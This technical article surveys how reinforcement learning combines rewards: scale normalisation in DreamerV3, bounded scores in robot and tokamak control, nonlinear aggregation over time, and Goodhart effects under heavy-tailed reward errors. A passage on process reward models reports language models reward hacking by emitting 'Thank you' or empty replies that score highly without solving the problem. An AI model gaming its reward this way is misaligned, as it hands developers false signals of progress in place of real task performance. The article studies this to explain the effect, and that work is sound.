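DreamerV3 is designed to treat small rewards differently from large ones. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) trained it on more than 150 tasks with one configuration. *Nature* published a version of the paper in 2025 as *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*. The system learns a model of its environment and trains its policy on futures that the model predicts. It deals with scale in two places.

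The first is prediction. DreamerV3 compresses large numbers with a function called symlog, and converts them back with its inverse:

symlog(x) = sign(x) ln(|x| + 1)

The compression turns a reward of 25 into 3.3 and a reward of 1,600 into 7.4, while small numbers hardly change and negative numbers keep their sign. This makes large numbers easier to learn. It doesn't change the goal, because DreamerV3 converts its predictions back to the original units before using them to improve the policy. If it maximised the compressed rewards instead, a ghost would be worth only about 2.3 pellets rather than 64.

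Averaging compressed values would cause an error, though. If a return is equally likely to be 0 or 1,000, the average of the two symlogs is 3.45, which converts back to about 31 instead of 500. For rewards and returns, Hafner and colleagues have the network assign probabilities to a fixed set of values, spaced closely near zero and more widely farther away. The prediction is the probability-weighted average of those values in original units, so it can be 500. The size of the update depends on the probabilities, not on how large the values are.

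DreamerV3 also adjusts for scale in the policy update, where it divides each advantage by max(1, S). S is the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent returns, smoothed over time. Using percentiles keeps a few extreme returns from setting the scale. If S is 2,000, an advantage of 400 becomes 0.2.

The 1 in max(1, S) keeps the divisor from falling below 1. Suppose the agent has not yet found any reward in a new game. All returns should be 0, but errors in the network's estimates spread them between 0 and 0.01. Dividing by 0.01 would turn a meaningless advantage of 0.004 into 0.4, twice the size of the real advantage above. Dividing by 1 leaves it at 0.004.

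DreamerV3's objective also includes a small bonus for keeping the policy random, which encourages exploration. The bonus acts as a second reward in a sum, and dividing the returns sets its size relative to them. Hafner and colleagues warn that noise magnified by this division can outweigh the bonus and stall exploration. They object to dividing by a standard deviation for the same reason, since it is close to zero when rewards are rare.

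The floor leaves returns below 1 at their original size, so the unit of reward still matters in that range. In a game whose real returns never exceed 0.01, useful advantages would be as small as the noise in the example.

These techniques don't always outperform simple reward clipping. *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023) added them to PPO. On Atari without reward clipping, they recovered most of the performance that clipping gives, but not quite all. *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes symlog as especially helpful in that setting. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap introduced DreamerV3's successor, Dreamer 4, in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, but researchers still build on DreamerV3. For example, *Density-Guided Bootstrap Boundaries for Latent World-Model Reinforcement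 Learning* (2026) keeps DreamerV3's return normalisation but changes which returns it uses to compute the statistics.

### Designing the bounds in advance

The designers of Atari games chose the point values long before anyone trained an agent on them. In physical control, the engineer usually writes the reward and can give every source of reward the same bounds from the start. *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018) does this for a set of simulated robots, partly to make learning curves easy to interpret and compare.

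The suite builds its rewards from a function called tolerance, which *dm_control* (2020) documents. The designer gives an acceptable interval for a quantity such as speed, and the function returns 1 inside it. Outside it, the function returns 0, or falls smoothly if the designer also sets a margin. One of the available curves, which *TARC* (2025) applies to a remote-controlled car, is

score = 1 / (1 + (sd)²)

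where d is the distance from the target and s controls how fast the score falls. To make the score equal v at a margin m, the designer sets s to √(1/v − 1)/m. If the score should be 0.1 at the margin, s is 3/m, and the score halfway to the margin is about 0.31.

Every score lies between 0 and 1, so their average and product do too. Designers often choose the product. *Task Aware Dreamer for Task Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the reward for walking as roughly a height score times a speed score, where the robot needs a height of at least 1.2 and a speed of at least 1. Multiplying the scores means that a low speed score reduces the reward for standing, whereas an average would give a robot that stood still at the right height at least half of the maximum reward.

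The margin decides how strict each score is. In *Nested Mixture of Experts* (2020), the reward for a one-legged hopping robot multiplies a height score with no margin by a speed score with a margin of 2. The height score can only be 0 or 1, so a robot just below the required height receives no reward at any speed.

### Holding a plasma in place

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to confine hot plasma for fusion research. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained controllers in a simulator and then ran them on TCV, a research tokamak in Switzerland. The controller sets the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. It has to meet several targets at once, including targets for the plasma's electric current, the shape of its boundary, and the position of its X-points, where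 the magnetic field in the cross-section drops to zero.

These errors come in different units, such as amperes and centimetres, so Degrave and colleagues convert each one to a score between 0 and 1. They then combine the scores with a weighted geometric mean or a smooth maximum. Under both rules, improving the worst score raises the reward most, but improving the others also raises it. If a run leaves the permitted range, the simulation stops and the controller gets a large negative reward, outside the 0-to-1 bounds.

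In one TCV experiment, the controller's root-mean-square error was 0.75 cm for the boundary and 0.62 kA for the current. The researchers had considered 2 cm and 5 kA reasonable aims.

Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, explain how the designer sets the scores. For each source, the designer picks a "good" error, which earns a score of 1, and a "bad" error, which earns 0.1. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025), on an American tokamak, uses a curve with these values, which simplifies to

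score = min(1, 2 / (1 + 19^x)), where x = (error − good) / (bad − good)

At the good error, x is 0 and the score is 2/2 = 1. At the bad error, x is 1 and the score is 2/20 = 0.1. For errors beyond the bad error, the score falls quickly towards 0.

The smooth maximum of scores r_1, ..., r_K with weights w_i is

S = (w_1 r_1 e^(αr_1) + ... + w_K r_K e^(αr_K)) / (w_1 e^(αr_1) + ... + w_K e^(αr_K))

This is an average in which each score's weight also depends on the score itself. At α = 0, it is the ordinary weighted average. When α is negative, lower scores get more weight. With α = −5 and equal w_i, a score of 0.9 gets e^(−3.5), or 3%, of the weight of a score of 0.2, and the result is 0.22. As α falls towards minus infinity, the relative weight of every score above the lowest shrinks to zero, so S approaches the minimum. A negative α makes the function a smooth minimum, so its name is misleading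 here. *High-Fidelity Data-Driven Dynamics Model for Reinforcement Learning-based Control in HL-3 Tokamak* (2024) also uses a smooth maximum to emphasise whichever variables the controller is handling worst.

### How one "bad" value changes which source governs

The three sources of the DIII-D reward are the plasma's boundary, its magnetic centre and its X-point. Each has a good error of 0 cm and a bad error of 8 cm, and α is −5. Suppose, with invented errors and equal weights, that the boundary is off by 2 cm, the centre by 1 cm and the X-point by 3 cm. The table shows each source's score and how fast the aggregate reward rises per centimetre as that source's error starts to shrink. The last two columns repeat the calculation after the designer lowers the boundary's bad error to 4 cm.

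| Source | Error | Score, all bad values 8 cm | Gain per cm | Score, boundary's bad value 4 cm | Gain per cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | 2 cm | 0.65 | 0.030 | 0.37 | 0.183 |
| Centre | 1 cm | 0.82 | −0.004 | 0.82 | −0.010 |
| X-point | 3 cm | 0.50 | 0.115 | 0.50 | 0.033 |
| Aggregate reward | | 0.58 | | 0.44 | |

The change makes the boundary dominate the reward instead of the X-point, even though the plasma is the same. A small correction to the X-point raises the reward almost four times as much as an equal correction to the boundary before the change, but less than a fifth as much after it.

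When the good value is 0, each score depends only on the error divided by the bad value, so the source with the largest ratio gets the lowest score. The X-point's ratio is 3/8, and the boundary's ratio exceeds that once its bad value drops below about 5.3 cm. Lowering a bad value has the same effect as measuring that source's error in a smaller unit.

The change is milder under a geometric mean. The gain from correcting the boundary rises from 0.053 to 0.107 per centimetre, while the gain from correcting the X-point falls from 0.059 to 0.049.

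The negative figures for the centre are not a rounding error. Differentiating S gives the marginal effect of source i as

p_i (1 + α(r_i − S))

where p_i is that source's share of the total weight. With α = −5, this is negative for any score more than 0.2 above the aggregate. Raising such a score reduces its own weight so much that the average falls. For two equally weighted sources, scores of 0.2 and 0.5 give 0.25, but scores of 0.2 and 1 give only 0.21. Tracey and colleagues warn that a strongly negative α removes the incentive to improve the better sources, and the formula shows that it can even create a small incentive to make them worse. This may matter little in practice when the sources improve together, as they say plasma objectives often do. A geometric mean or a true minimum never penalises an improvement.

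### When one score starts near zero

Products and minimums prevent a high score from making up for a failure elsewhere, but they can also leave progress almost unrewarded. In a product of two scores, raising one increases the reward in proportion to the other. If a fallen robot has a height score of 0.01, raising its speed score from 0.2 to 0.7 adds only 0.005 to the product and nothing to the minimum.

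The robot can still learn by raising the low score, provided that small improvements change the score noticeably. Far from the target, they may barely change it. On the DIII-D curve, moving from 1 cm away to the exact target adds 0.18 to a score, while moving from 16 cm to 15 cm away adds about 0.002. A new controller that makes large errors everywhere therefore gets little information from any of its scores.

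Tracey and colleagues tested how much this matters by changing the good and bad values from 0.005 and 0.05, apparently in metres, to a stricter 0 and 0.025. Each result is an average over five training runs.

In the easier task, where the controller only had to hold the plasma in its starting shape, the stricter reward cut the average shape error from 0.57 cm to 0.20 cm. Saturation may explain part of the improvement. Under the original settings, any error below 0.5 cm earned the full score, and the controllers trained that way ended up close to that value.

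The harder task was to form a "snowflake", a configuration with two X-points, and bring them together. Here, applying the stricter X-point reward from the start failed. The average X-point error rose from 0.67 cm to 1.20 cm and the average shape error from 1.1 cm to 4.5 cm, with wide variation between runs. The controllers typically failed to bring in the second X-point. Tracey and colleagues attribute the failure to the narrow reward curve and say the strongly negative α made the problem worse. Better control of the boundary might have helped a controller discover how to place the X-point, but the low X-point score kept that progress from showing in the combined reward.

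They noted that many choices of good and bad should in theory be roughly equivalent, because each only stretches a score without reordering it. That is true for a single source, but with several, these choices also change which improvement is worth more, as the table above shows. The best policy can therefore change, as well as the difficulty of finding it.

Designers have several ways to keep a usable signal early in training. The simplest is to use a curve that never reaches zero. Degrave and colleagues choose softplus or sigmoid curves for this reason, and *dm_control* offers four tolerance curves with this property. Taking a root also helps. If three scores are all 0.01 and one doubles, their product rises from 0.000001 to 0.000002, while their geometric mean rises from 0.010 to 0.013. An α closer to zero spreads the signal over more sources but gives less incentive to improve the worst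 one.

Training can also begin with a lenient reward and finish with a strict one. In the snowflake task, Tracey and colleagues first trained with the original settings, then continued with the stricter X-point values. The X-point error fell to 0.29 cm, compared with 0.54 cm for controllers that got the same extra training without the change. The controllers trained with the stricter values had slightly larger current and shape errors than the comparison group, but the differences were not statistically significant.

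Tightening the reward gradually worked less well. In the shape-holding task, the researchers lowered the bad value from 0.1 to 0.025 over roughly the first 60% of training and kept the good value at 0 throughout. The final shape error was 0.49 cm, not significantly better than under the original settings. They suspect that the network estimating future rewards could not adapt quickly enough, because each change in the settings changed the reward for the same plasma state, but they did not test this separately.

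Another remedy is to start some training runs partway through the task. In a task with several stages, the aggregate reward rose to about 80 out of 100 and stayed there for a long time because the controller had not learned to form an active X-point. Each attempt had to go through all the earlier stages first, and a full run of 10,000 steps took about five hours to simulate. Tracey and colleagues divided the task into two or three chunks and started some simulated runs at the beginning of a later chunk, with the plasma already in a suitable shape. Training became considerably faster, and the three-chunk version improved more smoothly than the original. They recommend keeping 25–50% of the runs at full length so that the controller also learns to connect the stages.

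Ending hopeless episodes early also saves time. The DIII-D training stops an episode when the plasma is more than 16 cm from its target, where the score is about 0.006 and the score curve is almost flat.

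## Rewards that arrive over time

A plasma controller receives thousands of rewards in one run, and two runs under the same policy can turn out differently. Training therefore has to combine rewards across sources, time steps and chance outcomes. With a weighted sum, the order of combining them doesn't affect the result, just as a spreadsheet's grand total is the same whether one adds the rows or the columns first. The order does matter with a minimum or a geometric mean, so the developer has to decide when to apply the rule.

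### Averaging before or after combining

In the hand-computed example, the quality and style scores were X = (0.9, 0.2), Y = (0.5, 0.5) and Z = (0.1, 0.95), and an even mix of X and Z averaged (0.5, 0.575). The table compares that mix with always giving Y.

| Rule | Always Y | Mix of X and Z, averaging the scores first | Mix of X and Z, combining the scores first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.000 | 1.075 | 1.075 |
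| Geometric mean | 0.500 | 0.536 | 0.366 |
| Minimum | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.150 |

Under the geometric mean, the mix beats Y if averaging comes first and loses to it if combining comes first.

The expected utility of returns (ESR, for "expected scalarised returns") applies the rule to each episode's totals and then averages the results. The utility of expected returns (SER) averages each source's totals over many episodes and then applies the rule once. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) illustrates SER with a company that processes many videos a day and cares about average power use, throughput and delay. It illustrates ESR with a patient who will go through a treatment once and is not helped by a good average over other patients.

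*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) points out that a policy can be optimal under SER and still score zero under ESR, if each episode does well on one objective or the other but never on both. Yet *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) found no work on such problems that used ESR, and *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* reports that most published algorithms still optimise SER or a linear rule.

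Language-model training is an exception because the usual algorithms compute an aggregate reward for each response and maximise its average, which is the expected scalarised return (ESR). If the aggregate is a minimum, a policy that balances the rewards only on average across responses therefore receives little reward.

### Applying the rule at every step

When an episode has many steps, the developer can also apply the rule at each step and add up the results. Mertens and colleagues use toxic exposure to show why one problem may need more than one of these timescales. Three workers with skill levels of 0.75, 0.6 and 0.2 share three daily tasks with toxicities of 70, 25 and 10. A worker of skill S on a task of toxicity T absorbs a dose of (1 − S)T, plus some noise. Harm follows an S-shaped curve whose midpoint is a dose of 25 for a single day and 400 for a 30-day month.

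Ignoring the noise, the most skilled worker absorbs 17.5 a day on the most toxic task, and the other two would absorb 28 and 56. A rule based only on single days keeps the most skilled worker on that task. After 30 days, that worker's total is 525, well above the monthly midpoint. Rotating the task lowers that total but puts someone else above the daily midpoint. Mertens and colleagues argue that a responsible employer has to consider all timescales at once, and that existing methods optimise for only one.

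### Why the best action depends on past rewards

Standard algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, which sets the value of a state equal to the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. It omits past rewards because, in a sum, they add the same amount to every option. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) explains that the equation no longer holds when a nonlinear rule applies to the reward totals of a whole episode.

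Peng and colleagues give an example with two sources of reward, in which an agent can earn a further (1, 1) or (10, 0). If it has earned nothing so far, the geometric mean of the totals is 1 for the first option and 0 for the second, so the first is better. If it has already earned (0, 10), the totals become (1, 11) and (10, 10), with geometric means of about 3.3 and 10, so the second is better. The better choice therefore depends on what the agent has already earned, even when its surroundings and options are the same.

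A taxi serves two neighbourhoods, A and B, and has three time steps left. Starting in A, it can give three rides there, one ride in each neighbourhood, or two rides in B after driving there. As with Y in the hand-computed example, no weighted sum selects the balanced option of one ride in each. The geometric mean does, but the taxi must then take a passenger on its first step in A and drive to B empty on its second. A policy that depends only on the current location can't do this reliably, because the taxi is in A both times.

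Their algorithm, reward-aware value iteration, adds the rewards collected so far to what the policy can see. Let s be the state, R the list of totals so far, t the number of steps left and W the aggregation rule. Without discounting, the value is

V(s, R, 0) = W(R)

V(s, R, t) = max over actions a of the average of V(s′, R + r(s, a), t − 1)

where s′ is the next state and the average runs over the possible next states. The rule W enters only at the end, when the totals are complete. The algorithm fills in these values backwards from t = 0.

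R can take a huge number of values, so the algorithm rounds each total down to a multiple of a step size α. Peng and colleagues prove that a small enough α gives a policy within any chosen error of the optimum if W is uniformly continuous, meaning that small changes in the totals cause only small changes in W. The amount of computation is proportional to (T/α)^d for T steps and d sources. With T = 100 and α = 1, that factor is 10,000 for two sources and 10 billion for five, so the method suits problems with few sources.

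They tested it on a simulated taxi with two to five queues of passengers, where each queue is a source. One objective was the geometric mean of the totals, which economists call Nash welfare. The other methods included a weighted sum, policies that switched between queues at fixed intervals, and an earlier learning algorithm that also uses past rewards.

| Queues | Geometric mean: reward-aware | Geometric mean: best other method | Minimum: reward-aware | Minimum: best other method |
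|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.56 | 6.41 | 3.00 | 4.07 |
| 3 | 5.00 | 3.46 | 2.00 | 2.03 |
| 4 | 2.19 | 1.60 | 1.70 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 2.31 | 1.18 | 1.70 | 0.00 |

The weighted sum scored zero on both objectives throughout. Reward-aware value iteration had the best geometric mean every time, but it was beaten on the minimum with two and three queues. An exactly optimal policy could not be beaten on the measure it maximises. One possible cause is that α was coarser in the experiments than the guarantee requires. The test environments were also deterministic, so the experiments show the benefit of remembering past rewards but provide little evidence about chance outcomes.

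### A minimum that needs no memory

Some nonlinear rules are easier to handle over time. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Reward Aggregation*, consider a single source and replace the sum over time with any summary that an algorithm can compute one reward at a time. For a minimum, the summary starts at infinity and each step updates it to

n ← min(r, γn)

where γ is the discount factor. Suppose the rewards are 3, 1 and 2, and γ = 1. Working backwards, the last reward gives min(2, ∞) = 2, the middle one gives min(1, 2) = 1, and the first gives min(3, 1) = 1. The same update can replace the Bellman equation in standard algorithms.

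The agent doesn't need to remember past rewards here as long as the environment is deterministic. The overall minimum is the lower of the past minimum and the future minimum, so raising the future minimum never lowers the overall one. With the geometric mean of the totals, the best choice can depend on past rewards, as the earlier example of (1, 1) and (10, 0) showed.

The problem returns when outcomes are random. Suppose the lowest reward so far is 1, and the agent can choose a future whose minimum is certain to be 2, or one whose minimum is 0 or 10 with equal probability. The gamble has the higher average future minimum, 5 against 2. But the safe choice is better once past rewards are included, because its overall minimum is 1, while the gamble's averages 0.5. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the order of averaging and aggregating matters in random environments and leave a full investigation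 to later work.

Discounting also means that an episode with positive rewards can have a lower minimum just because it lasts longer. For example, ten rewards of 1 with γ = 0.9 have a discounted minimum of 0.9⁹, or about 0.39.

When Tang and colleagues maximised the undiscounted minimum reward in a simulated moon landing, the lander descended cautiously. Maximising the highest reward made it thrust aggressively and raised the risk of hard landings. Maximising the sum minus the variance kept it in the air until the run ended, because successful landings and crashes both produce extreme rewards.

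### Harsanyi's argument for the sum

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding utilities together. His 1955 theorem is about people's preferences over gambles, and it has three premises. The first is that each person's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so a utility function can represent them by giving better gambles a higher expected utility. The second is that the group's preferences satisfy the same axioms. The third is that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every person in it is. It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant.

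The geometric mean must violate one of these premises, and which one depends on the order of averaging. Under SER, a coin flip between X and Z scores 0.536, more than X (0.424) or Z (0.308) alone. The axioms don't allow a coin flip to rank above both of its outcomes.

Under ESR, the geometric mean satisfies the axioms but violates the indifference premise. Suppose one policy's answers are both correct and safe half the time, and neither the other half. Another policy's answers are correct but unsafe half the time, and safe but wrong the other half. Each source scores 1 half the time under both policies, so the premise requires a tie. A sum produces one, but the average geometric mean is 0.5 for the first policy and 0 for the second.

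A developer who needs answers that are both correct and safe has good reason to reject that tie. The indifference premise is more plausible for separate people than for several requirements on one answer.

Harsanyi's theorem also doesn't justify adding raw scores. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, notes that the averages of the utilities must correctly rank gambles. If a sure score of 0.5 is better than a coin flip between 0 and 1, which has the same average, the raw score is not such a utility, and the developer would have to transform it before adding. The theorem assumes, too, that everyone agrees on the probabilities.

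### Sources with different discount rates

A sum over time can produce inconsistent behaviour if the sources discount the future at different rates. Pitis gives the example of an agent that chooses between work and play each day. Play earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two discounted totals.

| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
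| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. Today, the agent values tomorrow's play at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and tomorrow's work at 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. But the next day it recalculates, and play is again worth 0.5 and work 0.3. It therefore plays every day, which is the worst of the four plans.

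Pitis proves that no adjustment of the weights solves this in general. His theorem adds dynamic consistency to Harsanyi's premises, the requirement that today's preference about tomorrow's action match tomorrow's preference. It also requires the method to work for any set of individual preferences and to let every source count. No combined ranking meets all these conditions when discount rates may differ, but the problem disappears if the rates are equal.

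Pitis proposes letting the reward depend on the past. In the example, an agent that remembers having played on the first day can carry out the plan. His method adds one parameter per objective. Using one discount factor for all reward sources avoids the problem, though Pitis observes that earlier work assumed equal rates without justifying them.

### Whether one number is enough

In *Reward is Enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton proposed that maximising a scalar reward, a single number at each step, is enough to produce intelligence and its associated abilities. They said that such a reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives and attitudes to risk, and that methods for several objectives solve special cases.

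Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) disputed this in *Scalar reward is not enough*. They noted that linear weightings can't reach every good trade-off, and that no scalar can represent some strict priorities, where any gain on one objective outweighs every gain on another. They also argued that multiple rewards are the more general case, since a single reward is a list of rewards with one entry. A further, practical argument is that an agent that keeps its rewards separate can learn about several possible trade-offs at once and adapt quickly when priorities change, whereas an agent that sees only the total has no basis for doing so.

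In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) studied objectives that rank policies by their average returns on several sources of reward. They proved that a single Markovian reward, which depends only on the current state and action, can reproduce such a ranking only if the ranking corresponds to a weighted sum of those returns. It therefore cannot express the goal of maximising the lowest average return, unless one source is the lowest under every policy. They also proved that a Markovian reward cannot express the usual formulas for risk aversion in the total return when the discount factor is at least 0.5.

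These results depend on what it means to express an objective. Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank all policies correctly, because training rarely finds the optimal policy in a complex environment, so the ranking of imperfect policies matters too. If the reward only had to make one desired policy optimal, some scalar reward would work for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state.

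The limits also depend on what the state includes. Peng and colleagues' algorithm includes the running reward totals in the state, so a single reward of W(R) at the end of the episode expresses the nonlinear objective exactly. For a language model that earns one reward per response, a scalar reward can likewise express any rule that applies to each response separately, but not a nonlinear rule that applies to averages over many responses.

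### Adding up the steps of a solution

A language model that solves a problem step by step can earn a reward at every step. A single network, called a process reward model, scores each step, so one source provides a series of rewards. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) compared adding up the step scores with taking their minimum.

If each step's score lies between −1 and 1, the minimum stays within those bounds however long the solution is. The sum of n scores can lie anywhere between −n and n, so the limits on the sum grow with the number of steps. For example, twenty mediocre steps that score 0.3 each add up to 6, while five good steps that score 0.9 each add up to only 4.5.

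Cheng and colleagues show the effect of summing step rewards on a solution that ends in a wrong answer. The first three steps, which are general thinking, score 0.97, 0.75 and 0.99. The six steps that work through the problem score 0.90, −0.53, 0.70, −0.70, −0.22 and −0.32. Under summation, each step's return is the total from that step onwards, so the thinking steps get 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while all six working steps get negative returns. Training on these returns, before a reference level is subtracted, would make the thinking more likely and the working less likely, so the model would learn to think about problems without solving them.

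Their alternative gives the lowest score to the worst step and every step before it, and 0 to the steps after it. To implement this, they multiply each score r_i by the weight

exp(−r_i/T) / (exp(−r_1/T) + ... + exp(−r_n/T))

and then add up the results as usual. This is the tokamak controllers' smooth maximum with α = −1/T, applied to steps instead of sources. Training used T = 0.1, which puts nearly all the weight on the lowest scores. In the wrong solution above, even the milder T = 1 makes every return negative, with the largest penalty on the first incorrect step.

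Cheng and colleagues trained a process reward model on human judgements of individual steps. They then trained three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 mathematics problems, rewarding them with its step scores, a check of the final answer, or both. When they used both, only a tenth of the problems had an answer to check against.

With summation, training collapsed at step 25, with or without answer checks. By step 80, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen to around 30%, from 39.5% before training. With the minimum, the model reached 49.3% using step scores alone and 53.3% using both kinds of reward, compared with 48.3% using answer checks alone. On one benchmark, the runs using the minimum matched the accuracy of answer checks alone in about 30% as many training steps.

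One benchmark, AMC23, accounts for 4.5 points of the combined version's 5-point lead over answer checks alone, so the lead is less reliable than it appears. The combined version scored 82.5% on that benchmark, and answer checks alone scored 60.0%. The combined version also led on the other two models, by 3.8 and 2.7 points. All these figures come from the best checkpoint saved during each run, so they leave out any later decline.

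When step scores were the only reward, using their minimum delayed reward hacking until about training step 270. The step rewards then kept rising while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had begun to write things like "Thank you", or nothing at all. The process reward model reads from left to right, so it gave these replies high scores without being able to detect that no solution would follow. Cheng and colleagues blame this design, but the minimum may have contributed. An extra step can never raise a minimum, so if one empty remark gets a high score, writing more can't increase the reward.

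Answer checks on a tenth of the problems prevented this in the main experiment, but they didn't always keep training safe. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the step rewards in a combined run, the run collapsed at training step 365, a few updates after the answer check began accepting long, repetitive responses as correct.

It is also unclear how much of the minimum's advantage comes from its fixed bounds, because the minimum both limits the total and stops good steps from compensating for bad ones. A plain average of the step scores would have limited the total while still letting good steps compensate for bad ones, but none of the compared training runs used one.

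*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) also adds up rewards but bounds the total. It trains search agents on the accuracy of their final answer plus a bonus for finding relevant material along the way. Accuracy and accumulated progress each lie between 0 and 1, and progress has a weight of 0.25. The bonus therefore never exceeds 0.25, so a completely wrong answer always earns less than a completely correct one, however many searches the agent makes. The bonus can still change the ranking of answers that are closer in accuracy. An answer with an accuracy of 0.5 and full progress earns 0.75, while an answer with an accuracy of 0.7 and no progress earns 0.7.

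## A sum in which one part has no upper bound

Every measured reward equals V + E, where V is the response's true value to the developer and E is the error, meaning everything else that affects the score. The error acts like an extra reward source that the developer didn't choose. Training favours responses with a high sum, which can come from a high V or a high E. Which is more likely depends on how often each takes extreme values.

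### Normally distributed errors

Suppose V and E are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, and a response scores V + E = t. The probability density of V = v is then proportional to

exp(−v²/(2 Var(V))) × exp(−(t − v)²/(2 Var(E)))

This product is a normal curve in v, so its peak is also its average. The peak lies where v/Var(V) = (t − v)/Var(E), which gives

expected V = t × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E))

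The fraction is V's variance share, the measure of dominance defined at the start. If V has a standard deviation of 1 and a response scores 10, the expected V is 5 when the error's standard deviation is also 1, and 1 when the error's standard deviation is 3.

Even in the worse case, responses with higher scores are better on average. At a score of 100, the expected V would be 10. Selecting harder is an inefficient way to raise the expected V, but it doesn't lower it.

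### When the error has the heavier tail

A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the error's tail is heavy, and sufficiently heavier than that of V, selecting for increasingly extreme sums eventually returns the expected V to its ordinary average. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

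For example, suppose V is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the error is always at least 1 and exceeds any larger value x with probability 1/x³. The error's standard deviation is 0.87, so V accounts for 57% of the variance of the sum. The table shows the expected V of responses whose sum exceeds a threshold, both for this error and for a normal one.

| Threshold for the sum | Normal error, standard deviation 1 | Heavy-tailed error |
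|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.03 |

Mild selection helps with both errors, but strong selection helps only with the normal one. The variance share does not show this difference because it describes typical responses, and strong selection picks atypical ones.

For example, a good response with V = 2 needs an error above 8 to pass a threshold of 10, while an ordinary one with V = 0 needs an error above 10. With the normal error, the good response is about 80 million times as likely to pass. With the heavy-tailed error, it is only about twice as likely to pass, and at a threshold of 100 it is only 6% more likely.

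The theorem requires V and E to be independent and V to have a finite average. The error must be subexponential, which roughly means that when the sum of two independent errors is very large, it is almost always because just one of them is very large. V's tail must also be lighter than E's by more than a linear factor, meaning that t^p × Pr(V > t)/Pr(E > t) approaches 0 as t grows, for some p above 1.

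The proof extends the comparison above to every value of V. Selecting for sums above t multiplies the probability of each value v by a weight proportional to Pr(E > t − v)/Pr(E > t). Kwa and colleagues choose a cutoff h that grows slowly with t, and divide the values of V into four ranges:

- **Below −h:** V is rarely this low, and the weight is less than 1, so these values contribute almost nothing.
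- **From −h to h:** The error's tail is so flat that the weight is close to 1, and selection barely changes the distribution of V.
- **From h to t − h:** V and E would both have to be large, which is much less likely than one huge error.
- **Above t − h:** V would have to be close to t or higher, and its lighter tail makes this much rarer than a huge error.

As t grows, the range from −h to h comes to cover V's whole distribution and the other ranges stop affecting the expected V, which approaches its ordinary average.

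Kwa and colleagues also prove a converse. If Pr(E > t + 1)/Pr(E > t) approaches 0, as it does for a normally distributed error, and V has no upper limit, then the expected V grows without limit as the threshold rises.

An exponential error lies between these cases, because each extra point of error reduces its probability by the same factor. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) combines such an error with a V spread evenly between 0 and 1. The expected V then rises to a plateau as selection gets stronger. The paper's formula gives a plateau of 0.90 if the average error is 0.1 and 0.58 if it is 1, compared with 0.5 for no selection.

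### Errors that depend on the true value

Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues say it seems not to hold in practice. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop it. If V and E are jointly normal with covariance c, the fraction of a high score that comes from V becomes

(Var(V) + c) / (Var(V) + Var(E) + 2c)

They assume that V varies more than the error, which keeps this fraction positive. If the error varies more, a negative covariance can make it negative. For example, if V has variance 1, the error has variance 9, and their covariance is −2, the fraction is −1/6, so a score of 10 implies an expected V of about −1.7. Selecting for high scores then lowers the expected V even though neither tail is heavy.

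Their heavy-tailed example is worse than the independent one. V is never below 0 and averages 1, and responses with a low V tend to have larger errors. Under one choice of settings, the expected V is about 0.14 for responses with sums above 10 and about 0.003 for those with sums above 20, so strong selection drives V towards its minimum instead of its average. In this example, an error with a *lighter* tail makes V fall faster. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the harm can be unlimited if the error's tail is heaviest for the worst responses, even when the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of V.

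So a developer can't rely on errors averaging out. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, V is standard normal, and the error is normal with a variance of 4 when V is between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise. The highest scores come almost entirely from that middle range, so selecting for high scores can't push V much above 1.

### The KL penalty

Developers who train a language model on a reward model usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The aim is to keep the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. If π(y) is the trained policy's probability of giving response y, π₀(y) is the starting model's, and U = V + E is the measured reward, training maximises the average of

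U(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y))

The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies. The penalty is therefore one more term in a sum, and β is its weight.

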